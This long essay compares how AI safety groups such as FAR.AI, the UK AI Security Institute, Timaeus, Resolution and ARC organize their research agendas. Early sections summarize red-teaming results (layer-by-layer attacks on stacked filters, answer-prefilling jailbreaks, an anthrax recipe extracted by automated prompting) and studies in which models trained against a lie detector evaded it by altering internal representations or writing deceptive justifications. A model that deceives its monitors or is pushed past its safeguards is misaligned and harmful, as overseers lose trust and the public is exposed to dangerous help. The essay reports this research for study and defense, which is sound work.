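The robustness work grew the most. In 2023 FAR.AI's researchers found a simple strategy that consistently beat superhuman Go programs. The next year they tested three defenses, which stopped the known attacks but failed against new kinds of attack that the researchers then found. Since then they have worked mainly on language models. In 2025 they attacked safeguards made of several layers of filters by getting past one layer at a time. This worked in 71% of catastrophic-risk scenarios, while conventional attacks worked in none. In November 2026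 they reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, gives harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests if the attacker writes the opening of its answer.

In 2023 the staff also asked how to guarantee that a system would withstand attack. Most of their recent work has the more modest aim of showing where safeguards fail. Developers can use these results to fix particular weaknesses.

The deception agenda is the best example of the plan working as Gleave described it. In June 2025 FAR.AI's researchers studied whether training a model against a lie detector makes it honest or just better at lying. They found that either can happen. Models became honest under certain conditions, including that the detector caught most lies and a strong penalty kept the model close to its original behavior.

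They then tried a more realistic setting, in which models write code and can cheat. Some models changed their internal representations so that the detector no longer worked, while others wrote justifications that fooled it. Combining the detector's penalty with a strong enough penalty for drifting from the original model suppressed both behaviors. By June 2026 they had tested larger models and found that undetected deception fell as models grew, provided the detector's training examples covered the material used in the later training.

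That condition could be hard to meet, because nobody has examples of the lies a much more capable model might tell. Goodfire faces the same danger when it trains models against its probes. Still, the researchers extended an early result to a harder setting and then to larger models, which is how an organization should scale an agenda.

Work on value alignment, by contrast, declined. In October 2023 the staff published a method for giving an AI system its goals in ordinary language, and in March 2024 they published a study of how language models answer moral questions. Later entries under the label "alignment" are mostly about deception or other misbehavior. That work probably still uses some of the earlier expertise, since the lie-detector experiments train models on preferences between answers.

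### Nobody outside can see why

FAR.AI's public record doesn't show how its leaders made these choices or why value alignment stopped being a focus area. Several explanations are plausible. The results may have been disappointing. AI companies may have invested so much in learning from human feedback that the topic no longer counted as neglected. The work may also have ended because its researchers left, since Gleave is the only one of the organization's four leaders in 2022 who appears among the staff and board members on *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*.

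Or red-teaming may have had more customers. According to *Adam Gleave* (AI Frontiers), FAR.AI's red team tests models before release for developers including OpenAI, and after release for governments including the EU AI Office.

The first two explanations would count as good portfolio management. The third would mean that value alignment ended because of staff turnover, and the fourth that clients made the decision. An organization that explores several agendas needs good reasons for stopping some of them. A frank account of why value alignment ended would therefore be better evidence for FAR.AI's multi-agenda approach than another successful attack on a chatbot.

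AI companies are also customers for red-teaming, so it isn't obviously the kind of neglected work that the original rule called for. But companies have less reason to publish results that embarrass them. In July 2026 FAR.AI's staff launched a public ranking of safeguards after testing four leading models under identical conditions. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. A nonprofit is better placed than the companies to publish such a ranking, and would be more so if none of them were its clients.

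FAR.AI's description of itself has moved in the same direction. In 2023 its staff called it an incubator and accelerator. They now say they work on AI security research and "adoption", meaning they want developers and governments to use their findings. But they haven't settled on one label, as the home page is titled *FAR.AI is a research & education non-profit*. They also still say they explore a diverse portfolio of agendas, which fitted their three areas in 2023 better than their two in 2026.

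The Safe AI Forum, which runs meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, began under FAR.AI's legal and financial umbrella and became an independent nonprofit in May 2025. Although it wasn't a research agenda, it shows that a project can leave a multi-agenda organization without having failed.

### Five researchers, three agendas

At the end of 2023 FAR.AI had the equivalent of 11.5 full-time staff. Only five were technical, which meant fewer than two for each of its three focus areas. These teams were smaller than the ones Gleave had wanted to rescue, though outside collaborators helped and the group had already produced 13 papers. The leaders hoped to add up to five technical staff within a year, but had enough money to be comfortable hiring only one or two.

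Two years later, FAR.AI had the money. It had 15 researchers by January 2026, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* sets out a plan to reach more than 30 within a year. Splitting 15 people between two agendas would give teams of seven or eight, each close to the size of ARC. The real teams were probably smaller, because the plan also includes safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use) and a new technical governance division.

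FAR.AI's early portfolio was broad mostly in name, because its agendas got teams of a reasonable size only after the budget grew and the number of main agendas fell. This suggests that Gleave was right about the benefits of focus. Three agendas were probably too many for a group of five, but a group of 30 can run three or four and still give each one more people than a typical independent researcher could hire.

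### Why a government institute can't choose one risk

The UK AI Security Institute runs more lines of research than FAR.AI, but its leaders didn't arrive at this number by looking for neglected ideas. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced its creation in November 2023, and its job is to tell the government what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* (2025) lists six areas of risk:

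- cyberattacks
- dangerous uses of science
- crime
- AI systems that act outside human control
- effects on the economy and society
- manipulation of people

Other staff work on measuring AI capabilities in general, and on alignment and control. The institute's leaders prioritize risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, risks that the most advanced AI makes worse, and solutions that a government body is best placed to deliver.

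The institute is broad because the government needs someone to watch all of these risks. Most of its research areas aren't alternative routes to one goal, so they don't form a portfolio in the sense that applies to FAR.AI or Resolution. If the institute's staff misjudge the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks, good research on manipulation won't make up for it. The director also can't close the biological weapons team just because the crime team is getting better results.

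This is a good reason for breadth, in some ways stronger than FAR.AI's. Ministers need a single judgment about whether the overall situation is getting worse. In November 2026 the institute's staff gave them one in a letter that the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, quoted to a parliamentary committee. They believed, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). That claim covers safety techniques in general, so a group that had studied only one could hardly have made it.

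Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, gives another reason in *Reflections on AISI* (2026). Some risks are already here, while others may never appear, and they call for different kinds of work. Developers already have safeguards to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons, so the institute's staff can try to break them. When the staff began working on how to control untrustworthy AI systems, no developer had defenses in place, so researchers had to invent defenses and then attack them in a kind of game. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors to catch models that misbehave. Irving thinks alignment is even harder to study this way, and that governments should ideally work on both present and speculative risks.

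Practical work may also help secure funding for speculative work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how four experts used thousands of automated prompts to get a recipe for anthrax out of a chatbot. It also reports that the institute was the only government organization outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. The staff released their findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Irving says that people in government who use their freedom to get results tend to be given more of it. If so, results like the anthrax test may make ministers more willing to fund research on dangers that nobody can demonstrate yet.

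The institute's position has limits. It has no power to regulate, and AI companies don't tell its researchers how they train their best models. A government mandate also doesn't guarantee a large budget. The British government has backed its institute with £360 million, whereas the American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was to receive about $10 million in 2026. The British figure covers more than one year, but the gap is still very large.

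### The Alignment Project

In alignment, the institute came much closer to a true portfolio, mostly by paying people who worked elsewhere. Its Alignment Team planned to sketch a safety case for each promising agenda, look for gaps, and turn them into well-defined problems for specialists in existing fields such as theoretical computer science. The Alignment Project was a way to fund such specialists.

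Published figures for the fund differ, mainly because it grew. It started with £15 million in July 2025, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported. New partners added £12 million in February 2026, bringing the total to £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026). Resolution's founders, some of whom worked on the Alignment Team, later called it a £30 million project but gave no breakdown. They were probably rounding up, so £27 million is the better figure for the first round of grants.

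More than 800 applicants from 42 countries asked for funding. The institute's staff shortlisted 101, helped them improve their plans, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers. The institute funded 60 projects in eight countries, or about one application in 13. The average grant was roughly £450,000, enough for a small team but not for a new institute.

The projects differ from one another far more than the agendas within any single organization in this comparison. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, both in language that people can read. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT study how incentives and information shape behavior. One question they are asking is whether designers can influence an AI system by deciding what it remembers and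 forgets. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, which could help developers predict what sort of model they will get.

These bets could easily fail for unrelated reasons. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* similarly argues that today's dominant methods might not scale as expected, and that the field would then need outside work whose success doesn't depend on them. The institute also tests OpenAI's models, so the gift could look like a conflict of interest. OpenAI says its money has no influence on which projects receive grants.

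The Alignment Project weakens the case for putting a portfolio under one roof. No single organization is likely to hire two eminent economists, a group of Stanford physicists and Bengio's staff, and a grant lets each of them stay where they are. But the institute couldn't have run the fund well without its own alignment researchers, who set the problems, judged the proposals and were available to advise grantees.

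Staff interests also shaped the AI Security Institute's list of problems. *Our priority research areas* covers some fields in more detail than others, and tells applicants that much of the difference reflects what the staff and their collaborators happened to have worked on.

A second round was supposed to open in the summer of 2026, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says, without giving a reason, that a similar program is unlikely that year. The institute expects to offer other academic grants. The first round seems to have used up the £27 million, and several members of the Alignment Team, including Irving, left in 2026 to found Resolution.

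The institute itself was doing well. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Value alignment at FAR.AI also faded as the organization grew. Having several agendas protects the organization but not any particular agenda, and may even make one easier to drop. ARC's researchers don't have to worry about this, because their organization has no reason to exist without their agenda.

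### Urgent requests and political priorities

Thinly staffed teams are less of a problem at the institute than they were at FAR.AI. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, so even split evenly among nine or ten areas, each area would have about as many people as ARC. A more likely problem is that ministers want to talk to the staff who know the most, which could leave those staff less time for research.

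On November 30, 2026, Burnham asked the institute to publish its letter that same afternoon. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the staff must also publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. Burnham offered their expertise to other countries and to AI companies that want independent evaluations. These requests are all reasonable, but a researcher who spends a month answering them can't spend that month on a proof.

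Irving's own job changed in this way. At first, about 80% of Irving's technical advice concerned safety cases. By the end, only 20% was on a narrow topic, alignment, and the rest was spread across most of the institute's research teams. Irving enjoyed this and thinks it did a lot of good. In Irving's first few days, officials wanted help with the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies. But the broader role left less time for any one hard problem. Irving left the institute for family reasons and now works on alignment at Resolution.

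No public evidence shows that an urgent request has ended a specific long project at the institute, so this problem is plausible but unproven. Resolution's founders think AI companies face the same pressure from urgent work, and they worry about it in their own organization.

Politics has had a more visible effect. The trade association techUK (2025) reported that in February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and strengthened its focus on security risks. The institute's leaders say their research program has changed partly in response to "government and international priorities". But the agenda they published in May 2025 still included long-term safety research, such as alignment and control, and the Alignment Project began two months later.

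The institute has so far lasted through three prime ministers, and political attention has brought it more money, but a single budget could change that. If a funder loses interest in deception, FAR.AI's leaders can look for another foundation, whereas the institute's research areas all depend on the same government, even though they cover different risks.

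## The case for several bets in a federation: from Timaeus to Resolution

In 2026, Irving's team at the institute, which had funded 60 projects, joined people who had spent almost three years applying a single theory, singular learning theory, to AI safety. Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and a few colleagues had launched Timaeus for this purpose in October 2023. Daniel Murfet, the mathematician who established the agenda, later gave up a tenured post to direct research there. At the launch, the founders already expected to broaden their agenda over time. They wrote that their first two directions might fail, but that there were plenty of other ideas to draw on in mathematics and the sciences.

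### What the theory predicts

A network's loss landscape has one direction for every weight, and its height at each point is the network's error there. Training moves the network downhill. Two valleys can be equally deep but differ in shape. In a narrow valley, a small change to the weights raises the error sharply, while in a broad one many weights can change with little effect.

Watanabe measures this breadth with a number λ, the learning coefficient. As ε shrinks, the volume of the region of settings whose error is within ε of the lowest point shrinks roughly like ε to the power λ. If a network has a single weight w and its error is w², the region is twice the square root of ε wide, so λ is 1/2. If the error is w⁴, the valley floor is flatter, the region is twice the fourth root of ε wide, and λ is 1/4. For an ε of 0.0001, the first region is 0.02 wide and the second is 0.2. A low λ means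 a simple solution, in the sense that training doesn't have to set many weights precisely.

In textbook statistics, each parameter has its own separate effect, every valley is a bowl, and λ is half the number of parameters. Neural networks differ because many settings of the weights can give exactly the same behavior. Their valleys have flat floors that can cross one another, at points mathematicians call singularities, and λ can be far less than half the number of weights.

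The theory also predicts which valley a learner will prefer. It describes an ideal Bayesian learner, which considers every possible setting and weighs each by how well it fits the data. After n examples, this learner favors the solution with the lowest value of roughly

nL + λ log n

where L is the average error per example. The first term penalizes mistakes and the second penalizes complexity. To use made-up numbers, suppose a crude solution makes 0.01 more error per example than an elaborate one, but has a λ that is lower by 90. The learner prefers the crude solution until 0.01n exceeds 90 log n, which happens at about 104,000 examples. Then its preference flips. This flip is a phase transition, and Timaeus's founders hoped that the important structures inside networks form at such moments.

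If so, the training data would shape the landscape, the landscape would guide learning, and learning would determine which internal algorithms the network ends up with, and so how it behaves. Researchers could infer what a network has learned from the geometry around it, and developers could change the data to get a different result. But Watanabe's theorems are about the ideal learner, and developers train real networks by gradient descent, so nobody knew how much of the theory would carry over.

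### What Timaeus's researchers found

When they started, Timaeus's staff were mainly unsure whether structure forms in phase transitions, whether anyone could estimate the theory's central quantities at a useful scale, and whether its predictions held for realistic models. They estimate λ by randomly nudging a trained network's weights, while pulling them back toward low error, and recording how much the error rises on average. A larger rise means a narrower valley.

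By early 2024 they could do this accurately in deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters. These networks are simplified, so they are useful for checking the method but a poor guide to language models. In a small language model with 3 million parameters, they found transitions that weren't visible in the ordinary error curve.

Some transitions were gradual, however, and took many training steps, so the researchers began to call them "developmental stages", as biologists do. They also said they expected only some structure to form this way, but enough to make the approach worthwhile. They had become substantially more confident in the agenda, and the hidden transitions gave them good reason. But their claim had also become easier to satisfy, since gradual stages are less surprising than sudden ones.

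A later experiment tested the trade-off between error and complexity more directly by training small transformers on linear regression problems, in which the model sees a few data points and has to predict another. Models trained on only a few different problems memorized them, while models trained on many learned a general method. Models trained on an intermediate number learned the general method first and later switched to memorizing. The estimates of λ explain the pattern. Memorizing fits the training problems better, but the memorized solution becomes more complex as the number of problems grows, until it is too complex for the models to learn.

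This is probably the best evidence for the theory in Timaeus's record, because it explains something odd. It could also matter for safety, since a model that generalizes well halfway through training may not do so at the end.

By the end of 2024, Timaeus's staff had extended their methods to models with billions of parameters. They had feared that larger models would need an impossible number of random samples, but a few hundred were often enough for consistent measurements. They said this removed their main concerns about whether the work was practical. These results didn't show that the methods would work on the largest models, with hundreds of billions of parameters, or that a working theory would make any model safer.

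They were already working with the UK AI Security Institute to find out. One project tested whether the theory could distinguish a model that had memorized the answers to a test from one that could do the task. The other studied how far a model's weights can be compressed, which affects how easily a thief could steal them. The staff hoped to demonstrate concrete safety improvements on leading models within 6 to 12 months.

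### Why a bet that was going well was not enough

Timaeus's leaders decided to join a larger organization even though nobody had declared their bet a failure. Timaeus's *Latest News* lists a new paper on reinforcement learning and a call for job applicants, both from January 2026. Five months later, the leaders helped launch Resolution.

They gave two main reasons. Developers might be able to use the theory to work out when intervening in training would change a model's behavior most, but they can't use it to work out what the behavior should be. Resolution's founders compare this to having the knobs without knowing the settings. They also thought that small nonprofits had too little engineering capacity to affect how companies train the largest models within the two or three years that might remain.

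A third consideration was that AI systems had become useful for research. Coding agents had improved rapidly since late 2025, and an AI model had just disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. An institute of about a dozen people could use them too, but the founders wanted to build a large research operation around AI systems.

The new organization launched on June 10, 2026 as Sequent. Two weeks later the founders renamed it Resolution because a friend and former colleague had started a company called Sequent about a month before them. Resolution's staff say the new name refers partly to a method of proof in logic and partly to the resolution of singularities, a technique for turning a singular shape into a smooth one that is easier to analyze. Watanabe's theory relies on this technique.

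Resolution and Timaeus merged within a couple of months of the launch, according to a recruiting notice in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, and Timaeus stopped operating as a separate institute. After the merger, researchers were still publishing models through the Timaeus account on Hugging Face in mid-July.

Timaeus ended as an organization, but its agenda survived. At FAR.AI, by contrast, the value alignment agenda faded as the organization grew. Timaeus's leaders gave up an institute devoted to their theory to get more people and computing power to pursue it, and they now have to share those resources with other agendas.

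### Agendas that fill each other's gaps

The founders' main argument for one organization is that partial success in one area can make up for gaps in another. In their leading example, the knobs and settings, learning theory would identify the critical periods of training. Scalable oversight, which uses AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems, would help developers decide what to do in those periods.

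Help could also go the other way, from learning theory to debate. Irving describes a problem with debate in an interview that Tom Reed recorded on June 29, 2026 for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answer. A dishonest debater could win with a long, plausible argument containing a flaw that neither debater could find. The honest one could only insist that there must be a mistake somewhere. AI debaters might fail in the same way if training makes them better at building arguments than at finding errors. Whether training does this depends on what networks tend to learn, so a good learning theory might answer the question.

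Irving's own best guess is that a solution will combine scalable oversight, learning theory and the study of personas, which are bundles of traits that tend to go together in a model. For example, when researchers trained a model to write code with hidden security holes, it also began to praise dictators. If developers understood how such traits are linked, they might be able to preserve the good bundles as a model becomes more capable.

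This argument partly conflicts with the idea of a portfolio, in which any one agenda could be enough. Suppose two agendas each have an independent 10% chance of full success and a 30% chance of partial success. The chance that at least one fully succeeds is 19%. If two partial successes always add up to a full one, the chance of full success rises by nine points (0.3 × 0.3) to 28%.

But the founders say that singular learning theory can't provide the full picture by itself. Suppose, then, that one of the two agendas has no chance of full success and a 40% chance of partial success. The total chance of success is now 10% plus 0.3 × 0.4, or 22%, and more than half of it depends on combining the two agendas. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the case for including Timaeus's agenda depends on the agendas fitting together. Irving also says that insights from even one area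 could justify the whole organization, which is more plausible for some areas than for others.

### Six months is a long time

The founders also worry that separate organizations exchange ideas too slowly. Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive in two to three years. Groups that share their work every six months would have four to six exchanges before then, whereas colleagues who meet every week would have more than a hundred. Irving concedes that superintelligence could take ten years, in which case separate groups would have about 20 exchanges and the argument for merging would be weaker.

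The founders' main evidence is their own experience of working together, which they call a key motivation for joining forces. But that collaboration was between a government institute and a nonprofit on different continents. It shows that the two agendas have something to offer each other, and that researchers can discover this without a shared employer. The founders could reply that they would have got further if they had met more often, but even at Resolution some of them won't share a building, since most of the staff are to work in Berkeley and others in London, Melbourne and elsewhere.

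### Sharing the bills

The founders' financial argument may be the hardest to answer, though they introduce it as a cruder one. AI companies now sometimes keep their best models to themselves for long periods. They might lend one to outside researchers who can protect it, but good security is expensive. A security team costs much the same whether it supports one research agenda or six, so the agendas in a federation can share the expense.

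Computing power is a larger expense. The founders expect most of their impact to come from successfully automating research, which would use enormous numbers of tokens. They first set out to raise $100 million to $150 million, and planned to raise at least ten times more if the early work went well. They thought one large organization could raise this money more easily than several small ones.

Small institutes could in principle buy these services together and remain independent. FAR.AI began by lending engineers to other people's projects, and Resolution's founders hope to share their own automation tools with other nonprofits. They say they don't know whether sharing the tools is compatible with the security needed for access to the best models. If it isn't, that would be a strong reason to have everyone inside one organization.

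The founders also want to automate several agendas together because theory and experiment can catch each other's mistakes. Progress in theory is easier to check, since a computer can verify a proof, whereas a promising experimental result may mean little. Experiments can catch theories that are correct on paper but irrelevant to real networks. When researchers in one area find that their AI assistants have been making a subtle kind of error, those in the other areas can look for it too.

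The founders hope to get asymptotic guarantees, which are theorems showing that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behavior to a tolerable level given enough time and data. This is well short of a proof that a superintelligent system is safe. They don't expect to prove such theorems for neural networks, so they plan to prove them under simplifying assumptions and then bring actual training as close to those assumptions as they can.

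### Directors with their own teams

A merger could destroy whatever made the small groups good. The founders think small alignment teams succeed because they have focus, opinionated leaders and distinct cultures, and spend little time on coordination. So the founders plan to give a handful of research directors, who report to Irving, substantial autonomy over the direction, culture and hiring of their own areas.

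The areas don't have to be the same size, and Irving thinks a few people can be enough for some of them. He also doesn't want everyone to share his view of how the pieces fit together. A director therefore keeps much of the freedom of a small institute's head, without having to raise money or build a security team, but gives up the final say over resources. The founders haven't described how Irving would divide computing power between two directors who both want more of it, and that may matter more than who controls hiring.

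Resolution's original target was 40 to 80 full-time staff after two years. It can afford this with the grant from Coefficient Giving, which its founders secured in six weeks. The base grant of $108 million pays for people, tokens and small or medium-sized experiments, but not large training runs, and includes a small budget for grants to other groups. Another $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. The full $160 million is 64 times what Timaeus had for 2025, although it will presumably last more than one year.

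Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, a job advertisement from September 2026, lists five salary levels, the second of which is $346,000. Sixty people at that level would cost about $21 million a year before benefits. The base grant could pay them for five years if Resolution bought no computing power, so it could fund a good deal of both staff and computing power.

### Who loses when Resolution hires?

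The founders raise the objection that they may take senior researchers from smaller groups. They say a shortage of people experienced enough to help found teams already limits how fast funders can spend their money, and that hiring these researchers may make the shortage worse.

In early 2024, Timaeus's staff said they were short of senior researchers who could set directions and lead projects. They were also paying well below the standard rates in AI safety and expected to lose excellent people in the long run. Resolution's advertisement lists salaries from $236,000 to $930,000. One researcher paid at the top of that range would have used more than a third of Timaeus's funding for 2025.

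In reply, the founders plan to publish quickly and openly, unless a result could be dangerous, and hope to share tools where security allows. They say they will urge funders to support smaller organizations and may make more grants of their own. These measures would help other groups use Resolution's work, but a group whose research director had left for Berkeley would still need to find a new one.

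Irving's plan to recruit strong mathematicians, computer scientists and physicists from outside the field is a better answer, because it adds researchers to the field instead of moving them around within it. But some of the early hires came from within the field. MATS's *David Demitri Africa* describes one of them, who worked at the UK institute and is now a research scientist at Resolution. Moving a whole team may do little harm if its members keep doing the same work with more support, which is roughly what happened to Timaeus. The harm would be greater if a small institute lost the one person able to lead it.

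At launch, the founders didn't plan to hire people who still needed substantial mentoring, and they worried that this could reduce opportunities for newcomers.

### One funder for every bet

Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. The founders intend to raise larger sums from several sources once they can show that partly automated research works, and they hope for new money from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic's shares start trading. Until then, although learning theory and debate rest on different science, both would lose their funding if Coefficient Giving lost confidence in the leadership, even if one was doing well.

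The conditional $52 million is tied to hiring, which gives the founders a reason to grow quickly. The easiest way to hire experienced people quickly is to recruit them from other safety groups, so the funding encourages the founders to risk harming those groups, even though they hope to limit the harm.

### Could the portfolio shrink to one approach?

Resolution's founders chose independence partly to escape the pull toward uniformity they see at AI companies. They hope to resist the same pull in their own organization by making the portfolio part of the culture from the start.

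Reed asked whether short timelines might force Irving to put everything into a single bet. Irving doubted it. Adding computing power to one area brings diminishing returns, so some of the money would usually do more good elsewhere. People may also still be arguing about timelines a week before someone trains a superintelligent model, so nobody would know when to commit to a single bet. He also doesn't want researchers to fear losing their jobs or all of their resources in a sudden change of plan.

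The first two points are sound reasons to keep several agendas going. The last is also decent management, but it limits how sharply Irving can rebalance, and being able to rebalance is supposed to be an advantage of a multi-agenda organization. If an agenda stops looking promising, its team will keep some resources for a while. This makes the organization less likely to drift toward one approach, but it also makes it harder to respond quickly when an agenda fails.

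The agendas could also become more alike without anyone deciding to narrow them. If every team uses the same AI systems to find proofs and run experiments, the blind spots of those systems will affect every team. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Irving and his colleagues, discusses mistakes in automated research that are very hard to catch. The founders hope that one team will warn the others, but a team can only warn them about mistakes it notices.

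### The first months

By the summer, Resolution had office space and nearly 30 staff, including those from Timaeus. A later operations job listing on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* describes it as growing to more than 60 people in six months, well ahead of the original schedule.

The portfolio has changed too. By the end of June, Irving's list of initial areas no longer included heuristic arguments, ARC's subject, which had been in the launch plan. The list had added philosophy and now showed complexity theory and agent foundations as separate areas. Agent foundations is the theoretical study of how minds reason, set goals and deal with other minds. In September the philosophy team was still developing its agenda and looking for people to help shape it. Its possible topics include what honesty means for a model and which kinds of conceptual research, if any, people should leave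 to AI systems.

The new agent foundations team is the clearest example of a federation so far. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen names four other members: Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. They plan to continue in the spirit of a former team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety nonprofit, with projects on concepts, trust, and better foundations for game theory. They also intend to hire interns and junior researchers later, which should partly address the founders' worry about openings for newcomers.

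Gillen thinks this work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that slowing the race toward it generally matters more than technical safety research. That is a strange fit for an organization whose founders merged partly because they thought they might have only two or three years. But the team's work makes the portfolio more varied, since it could be useful if the founders are wrong about the timing.

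Gillen also worried that Resolution's work on automation might help make AI systems more capable. Gillen's best guess is that Resolution will stick to making good use of existing systems. The team joined partly to try using AI to speed up its own research, but made clear that joining was not a moral or technical endorsement of everything else at Resolution. A single-agenda institute would have trouble employing people on those terms.

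New teams and a larger payroll don't show whether the agendas are helping each other. Irving has said he wants results like a proof or a small experiment showing that one training method fails where another succeeds, so that AI companies know which to try. He would be equally glad to publish an obstacle that nobody can get around. Complexity theorists celebrate such results, and one from Resolution might support the case for slowing down.

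## Does a single agenda recruit and motivate researchers better?

Resolution is growing quickly with several agendas and generous salaries, so an organization doesn't need a single agenda to hire people. But a single agenda might still help by attracting people who already believe in it, letting outsiders judge whether they would fit in, and assuring staff that the organization will use their good ideas.

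### People who already believe

Van den Steen (2005), in *Organizational Beliefs and Managerial Vision*, models a labor market in which people disagree about the right course of action. A manager with strong beliefs, which Van den Steen calls "vision", will probably support work that fits those beliefs. People who share the beliefs expect to do well under that manager, so they apply, while people who disagree look elsewhere. The staff end up thinking like the manager even if the manager never persuades anyone. A firm may do best to hire a manager with vision, because shared beliefs give the firm direction and affect how well people coordinate and how hard they try.

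A drawback of recruiting for a single agenda is that fewer people inside the organization doubt it. Suppose five researchers put an agenda's chance of success at 1, 2, 3, 6 and 13%, and only those who put it at 5% or more take the job. The average estimate is 5% among all five, but 9.5% among the two who join. Those two could be right, but a funder can learn very little from their agreement, because everyone who disagreed stayed away.

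Researchers who join despite doubting the agenda may keep quiet about their doubts. In *Birds of a Feather*, Van den Steen and Li (2020) find that shared beliefs lead to social norms, which people may enforce even when they privately disagree with them.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) seems to handle this fairly well. It has directed readers to Matolcsi's critique of its agenda on its own blog. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano asks readers to consider working there, but also gives the 10% odds and one of the main arguments against joining. Still, Matolcsi had already left when the critique appeared, and it is harder to know how often current staff argue that the whole plan is wrong.

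### What the job notices ask for

If single-agenda organizations rely on researchers who believe in the agenda, they might ask for that belief in their job notices, as Goodfire does. On its *Careers* page, it invites people who "believe that understanding AI systems is essential for our future". In an older notice for a research scientist, Goodfire described its belief in interpretability and told applicants that everything it did served that mission.

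The Alignment Research Center (ARC) instead looks for a strong background in a theoretical subject such as mathematics, physics or computer science, and its current hiring page lists machine learning experience as a bonus. Timaeus was also flexible when it advertised for three scientists and an engineer in the spring of 2026, during its last months as a separate institute. It told applicants that they didn't need to know singular learning theory in depth.

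FAR.AI and Resolution offer researchers more choice. *Research Scientist*, a FAR.AI job notice from the period when GPT-5 was new, lists openings in red-teaming, infrastructure, deception, robustness and interpretability. New scientists choose which "pod" to join based on their interests. A pod is a lasting team that can move from project to project. Senior researchers can propose their own agenda.

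Resolution's general opening for scientists covers scalable oversight, learning theory, complexity theory and related work, according to the summary in the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Scientist*. Resolution looks for certain beliefs, but they are broader than those Goodfire looks for. When it announced its grant, Resolution invited theorists who agree that alignment research needs to move quickly, and experimentalists who agree that it needs more rigor.

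Someone who joins a multi-agenda organization to work on one agenda runs the risk that the agenda may change. FAR.AI was recruiting for interpretability at the time of that notice, but by late 2026 interpretability was no longer a separate agenda there. A pod can continue after such a change, but its members may no longer be doing the work they joined to do.

These notices can't show which organizations recruit better, partly because pay differs so much. Goodfire's *Research Lead, Training* (2026) offers $400,000 to $600,000 a year plus equity. The Alignment Research Center's older notice, *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, lists most salaries between $150,000 and $400,000. A researcher who chooses Goodfire may believe in interpretability, want the money, or both.

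The hiring procedures also count against the idea that a clear agenda lets outsiders judge their own fit. Most of ARC's staff start as visiting researchers, typically for ten weeks, so that both sides can judge the fit. In the older notice, ARC expected to invite only about half of its visitors to stay. FAR.AI uses a 72-minute programming test, two interviews and a paid trial of up to a week. For its philosophy team, Resolution plans a short interview, a timed and paid test, and a final conversation. ARC has the narrowest agenda of the three and by far the longest trial. Theoretical talent may take longer to assess, but ARC still needs to assess it despite having a clear agenda.

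### Problems an outsider can pick up

ARC has done better at giving outsiders something to work on. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* is a physicist's account of a two-week visit. The physicist had known of ARC since it began but had thought its approach unusually abstract. During the visit, the staff supplied small problems suited to a background in statistical physics. The physicist found ARC's problems "astonishingly concrete" and spent days at a whiteboard arguing about combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

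This is only one person's experience, and it began with a personal invitation from Winer, but in this case having a well-defined problem seems to have mattered more than having only one. ARC was already a small organization with a distinctive mission when its work seemed abstract to the visitor, and the work became easier to understand once its researchers had the matching sampling principle.

ARC has since turned part of its agenda into a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which it runs with the competition platform AIcrowd. Contestants write an algorithm that takes the weights of a randomly generated network and estimates each output's average value over random inputs. The goal is to minimize the average squared error with a limited amount of computation. Sampling is allowed, but ARC's researchers expect the best algorithms not to use it at all.

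*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) needs help because its own methods beat sampling on very wide networks but break down as networks get deeper. The warm-up round used networks with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each. jamesrahenry's *Predicting a network without running* describes a later version with 32 layers and more than $150,000 in prizes over two phases. ARC's researchers hope to solve the problem for random networks and then adapt the solution to each step of training.

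Contestants can use any method and as much help from AI as they like. ARC is running the contest partly to learn whether language models can make progress on its central problems when there is a clear score to improve. A high score might come from code that nobody understands, so ARC also offers separate prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 for the method that most improves its researchers' understanding. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, staff award these prizes at their discretion and are less interested in opaque code written by AI.

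Contestants don't have to believe in ARC's bets or even care about AI safety, so the contest brings in some of the people whom Van den Steen's sorting would keep out. However, they work on the problem ARC chose and have no say in whether it is the right one.

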